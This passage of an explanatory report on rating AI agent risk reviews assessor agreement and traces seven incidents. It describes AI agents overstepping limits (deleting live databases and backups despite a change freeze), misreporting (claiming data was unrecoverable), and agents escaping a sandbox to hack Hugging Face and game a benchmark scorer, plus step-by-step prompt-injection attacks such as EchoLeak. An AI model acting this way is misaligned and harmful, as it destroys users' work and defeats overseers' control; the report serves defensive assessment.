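In the original invoice agent, an incoming email influences the model and the model schedules a payment, so the distance is 2. Requiring an employee to approve every payment would lengthen that route to three steps. But the measure uses the shortest route, and an incoming email could still lead the model to email anyone in two steps, so the agent's score would stay at 2. Steps also count equally unless the assessor weights them differently, so an employee who approves every payment without checking adds as much distance as one who phones the supplier to check.

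The two measures could be used together to test the flow view, which implies that agents with longer distances have lower unsafe action rates. No later study appears to have done this, or to have used either measure by name. *MasDrift* (2026) uses something close to the unsafe action rate for teams of agents, and counts attempted and completed violations separately. It also records near misses, in which a restriction gets lost as one agent hands work to another but no violation has happened yet. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) adds severity, so a leaked supplier list need not count the same as a misfiled draft. It grades each action by whether someone can reverse it, whether it affects other people and whether it gives anyone new access.

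### Whether two assessors agree

The best evidence on reliability concerns OWASP's AIVSS. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people from universities and companies used it to rate threats to AP2, a protocol for agent payments. Each person rated 15 of 25 threats, and software calculated the scores. Pairs of raters reached the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98).

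The raters agreed well, but under favourable conditions. They practised on two examples and received a fixed description of the system for each threat. Someone assessing a real agent must first find out what it can do, and may overlook a tool. The raters also rated individual threats, so the study doesn't show that two people would give a whole agent the same rating.

*AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of agent projects, shows how much ratings depend on the evidence judges receive. Two panels of judges gave 27 of 30 projects the same level when they worked from the same file of evidence. With different files, they often disagreed even about whether there was enough evidence to rate a feature. For the features that determine a project's level, chance-corrected agreement on that question fell from 0.81 to 0.29.

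In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one level on 96.7%. In Huang's grid, a one-level difference is enough to move the invoice agent from 6 to 9. If assessors had a 60% chance of agreeing on each of Kim and colleagues' seven dimensions, independently of the others, they would give the same seven ratings to only about 3% of agents.

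*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) averages a panel's scores, but its researchers did not keep the individual ones, so no one can check how reliable the ratings are.

### Whether ratings predict harm

No published study appears to have compared agents' ratings with the harm they later caused. There is also little evidence for many recommended controls. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 links between a safeguard and an attack in the literature, but researchers had directly tested only 278 of them.

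Settling this question would take two studies. One is an experiment with 16 versions of an agent, one for each combination of low and high settings on the four dimensions. Every version would use the same model and tasks, and attackers would have the same time to adapt to each. The researchers would count verified effects by severity and record attempts separately. They would also run the most capable version with its dangerous paths blocked, to distinguish the conjunction view from the flow view. They would then repeat everything with a second model.

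The other study would follow several hundred agents in real companies. At the start, two assessors would independently gather evidence and rate each agent. A year later, researchers who did not know the ratings would count incidents and near misses, adjusting for how much each agent had worked and how many attacks had reached it. They could check whether a detailed score predicted harm better than the Rule of Two's three questions. They would also have to record every control that a company added because of a rating. Otherwise, if a score correctly identified the most dangerous agents and companies restricted them, the score would look wrong because those agents then caused less harm.

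## Which dimension failed in real incidents?

Until someone runs such studies, incidents are the best evidence of which limits fail in practice. Seven public cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to trace, at least roughly, what the agent could do, who supervised it and what would have stopped the damage. Two were harmless demonstrations by security researchers. In the other five, someone lost data or had an intruder in their systems.

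### Two demonstrated leaks

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an employee's data. Copilot answered questions using any email or file the employee could open. It could not send email, and nobody checked its answers before they appeared on the screen.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past each safeguard.

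1. Microsoft's injection filter missed the email because it was worded like an ordinary request to a colleague.
2. When the employee later asked about a confidential matter, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal files. It followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details into a web address in its answer.
3. A second filter removed ordinary links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common link format.
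4. The chat window loaded images automatically, but only from approved sites. One approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch the attacker's address on request and so pass on the data.

The employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, a month before it became public, and said that no attacker had used it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak's CVSS score, which measures what an attacker could have done, was 9.3, the same as for the hidden passage in the fake invoice.

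Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind, where "real-world" refers to the product, since there were no victims. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considers it a variant of a familiar attack.

An assessor who looked only at Copilot's tools could easily have missed the danger. On Kim and colleagues' scale, an assistant that only retrieves information and replies rates 2 out of 3 for "action". The data left through the chat window, which their scale covers under "user interface".

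The change most likely to have stopped EchoLeak is a restriction on data flow that keeps outside email out of the context window when an employee asks about internal files. Blocking automatic image loading would have been less effective, because the employee could still have clicked a link that contained the data. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and instructing the model not to obey it, but this works only if the model complies. Leaving the email out avoids that dependence, although Copilot would then sometimes miss relevant information. Microsoft reportedly added an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

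The second demonstration used GitHub, where developers store code in repositories that can be public or private. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent, Claude Desktop, connected to GitHub's MCP server. This one tool gave the agent all three abilities of the lethal trifecta.

The researchers created a user with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They then filed an issue, or public problem report, on the game. According to Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they wrote that the game's author deserved more recognition and asked for a chapter about the author based on all of the author's repositories. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and published a chapter that included the invented user's salary and plans to move to South America.

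Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who read the proposed chapter would probably have noticed the salary.

Invariant Labs recommends a rule that limits each session to one repository. This would have stopped the leak, because the agent could not have opened a private repository after reading the public issue. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but a GitHub token valid for only one repository would have had a similar effect. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its MCP server would check tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets. That closes a common route for stolen credentials, but the check would probably have missed the salary in this leak, because a salary is not a credential.

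### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, thieves used an AI agent's credentials to steal data on a large scale, without having to manipulate the agent. The agent was Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Drift records conversations and looks up customers through other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records, and it held access tokens for these connections.

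An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, according to The Record. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

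One of them was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft from its logs. The intruder first logged in on 12 August and spent several days exploring. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then tried to hide the theft by deleting the record of the export. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare six days later.

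Cloudflare does not ask customers for secrets in support cases, but some had pasted them in anyway, which made the chatbot's access more sensitive than Cloudflare intended. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse.

The damage in this incident depended on how much each stolen token could access. A chatbot that passes on messages from visitors probably needs to create support cases, but not to export all of them. A token limited to creating cases would have prevented the theft from Cloudflare. A more resistant model would have made no difference, because the intruder never sent the chatbot a message. Flow control inside the agent would not have helped either, since the stolen tokens worked without the agent.

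Cloudflare also recommends accepting tokens only from approved network addresses. This would have blocked logins from the rented servers the intruder used. But the intruder had also been inside Drift's own cloud systems and might have been able to use the tokens from there. Short-lived tokens alone would have offered limited protection, because the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens, which are used to obtain new ones.

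### Three deletions without an attacker

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent, which builds software from plain-language requests. The agent could change the live database of the application it was building. According to Fortune (2025), it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval, but no software enforced either instruction.

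The model then wrote that Lemkin could not restore the data, which was false, and he recovered it himself. When asked what had happened, the model generated the reply that it had panicked. News reports repeated this widely, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text and can be false, and this model had just been wrong about something easy to check.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which would have prevented the deletion. The Stack called the affair "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup", because Replit had backups that could restore a project with one click. The lasting loss seems to have been small, but Lemkin could not stop the agent even though he was supervising it closely enough to post about it.

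A more serious deletion followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, found a credential in the company's code during a routine task. The agent used the credential to reach the live database, then deleted the database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds (Smith, 2026; Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*).

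Watching the agent work would not have helped, because nobody can read a command and interrupt an agent in nine seconds. The simplest fix would have been to keep the credential out of the code. Storing the backups where the credential did not work would have made the deletion much less serious, though it would not have prevented it. The original invoice agent also has a credential stored in a file, since its permanent payment key is in a configuration file.

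In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and nobody was supervising it. Months of work disappeared, so there was evidently no usable backup. If the agent had worked on a copy of the footage, the season would have survived.

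### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents in the July 2026 incident had no permission to use the systems they damaged. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could exploit software flaws (OpenAI, 2026). To measure their full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. It ran the agents in an isolated environment where they could use the network only to install software packages through an internal server.

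The agents found an unknown flaw in that server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the benchmark, internal credentials, a database, computing clusters and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at other services.

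OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible.

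OpenAI first said the agents wanted the benchmark's solutions. The evaluator METR and the research organisation Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and reasoning, and concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly, and they wanted to make the scorer accept those answers. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

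The hardest 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of time to work on it. A time limit might therefore have helped, but the most direct fix would have been to run the agents without a network connection and copy in the necessary packages beforehand. This fix is less certain than those for the other cases, because agents that can find unknown flaws might have found another way out.

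Better monitoring could have shortened the attack, though it would not have prevented the escape. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely.

### The cases by dimension

For each incident, the table lists changes that would probably have stopped it while leaving the agent able to do most of its job. A dash means no such change is apparent on that dimension.

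| Incident | Outside attacker | Loss | Tool integration | Access sensitivity | Autonomy | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes (demonstration) | None known | – | – | – | Keep outside email apart from internal files |
| GitHub | Yes (demonstration) | None | No tool for publishing | Token for one repository | User reads the text before it is published | One repository per session |
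| Salesloft Drift | Yes | Customer data and credentials | – | Tokens that cannot export all records | – | – |
| Replit | No | Database, later restored | Database tool that cannot delete | Separate development database | Enforced approval for changes to live data | – |
| PocketOS | No | Database and backups | Sandbox with no network | No live credential in the code | Enforced approval for deletions | – |
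| TV season | No | Months of editing | File tools that cannot delete | A copy of the footage | Enforced approval for deletions | – |
| Hugging Face | No | Exposed data and credentials | – | – | – | No network connection |

Limiting access would have stopped five of the seven incidents, and controlling data flow would have stopped three. At least one of these two measures would have stopped each of the seven. Limiting tools would have stopped four incidents, and requiring approval would have stopped the same four.

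Attributing an incident to one dimension can be partly a judgment call, so these numbers don't show that access "failed" five times. For example, any of three dimensions could have prevented the Replit deletion. Separate databases are the most attractive remedy there because they require nobody's attention and barely limit what the agent can do. The EchoLeak, Drift and Hugging Face incidents are more informative because only one dimension offered a clear remedy in each.

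Three of the seven incidents needed an outside attacker, and of those, only Drift is known to have harmed anyone. Neither case of prompt injection had a real victim. The confirmed damage came from stolen credentials, agents' own errors and agents that broke out of a test.

The agent in EchoLeak broke the Rule of Two, and so did the agent in the GitHub leak unless the user kept the default confirmations. Drift probably broke it too, since it read messages from strangers, could open customer records and replied without supervision. Supervising its replies would have satisfied the rule but would not have prevented the theft. As far as the reports show, the agents that deleted data had no untrusted input, so they complied. OpenAI's agents also complied as designed, because they were supposed to have neither sensitive access nor a way to communicate. The rule identified the cases with an outside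 attacker and missed the others, which fits Meta's description of its scope.

An approval step could have caught the GitHub leak and the three deletions, but only with an attentive reviewer and, as the Replit case showed, software that enforces the step. In the other three cases, there was no suitable request to approve. EchoLeak sent the data out as the answer appeared, the Drift intruder did not use the agent, and OpenAI's agents had already escaped their limits. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of those agents' actions, far more than anyone could have approved one by one.

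### Which incidents become public

Seven cases selected for variety cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Even in a random sample, four out of seven would be consistent with a true share from about 18% to 90%.

The incidents in this set are also far from a random sample. The owner of a deleted database notices at once, but the owner of a copied file may not, because the original is still there. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak would have seen a broken image and probably thought nothing of it. This may be part of the reason the set contains no real victims of prompt injection. Researchers also often report injection flaws before anyone exploits them, which produces many demonstrations but few victims.

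Larger collections do not solve this problem, because their inclusion rules determine which kinds of incident they contain. The security company Cyera counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, all without an attacker. Truong-Le and colleagues left ordinary model errors out of their collection of attacks. An assessor who relied on either collection alone would misjudge how much attackers matter. The AI Incident Database includes the GitHub demonstration, so counting every entry in the database as harm would overstate the damage.

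Early reports can also be wrong. OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive went uncorrected for about five weeks, until METR and Redwood published their analysis. Mallett's article on PocketOS wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which only supplied the model. Such errors can mislead an assessor who uses an incident to decide whether the model, the tool or the company's own settings were at fault.

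The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. A complete log would make the kinds of failure easier to compare, but assessors would also need to know how many agents ran without trouble. Suppose companies ran 10,000 unsupervised agents and 1,000 supervised ones, and the log contained 40 incidents with unsupervised agents and 10 with supervised ones. The supervised agents would have the higher incident rate, 1% compared with 0.4%, despite having a quarter as many incidents.
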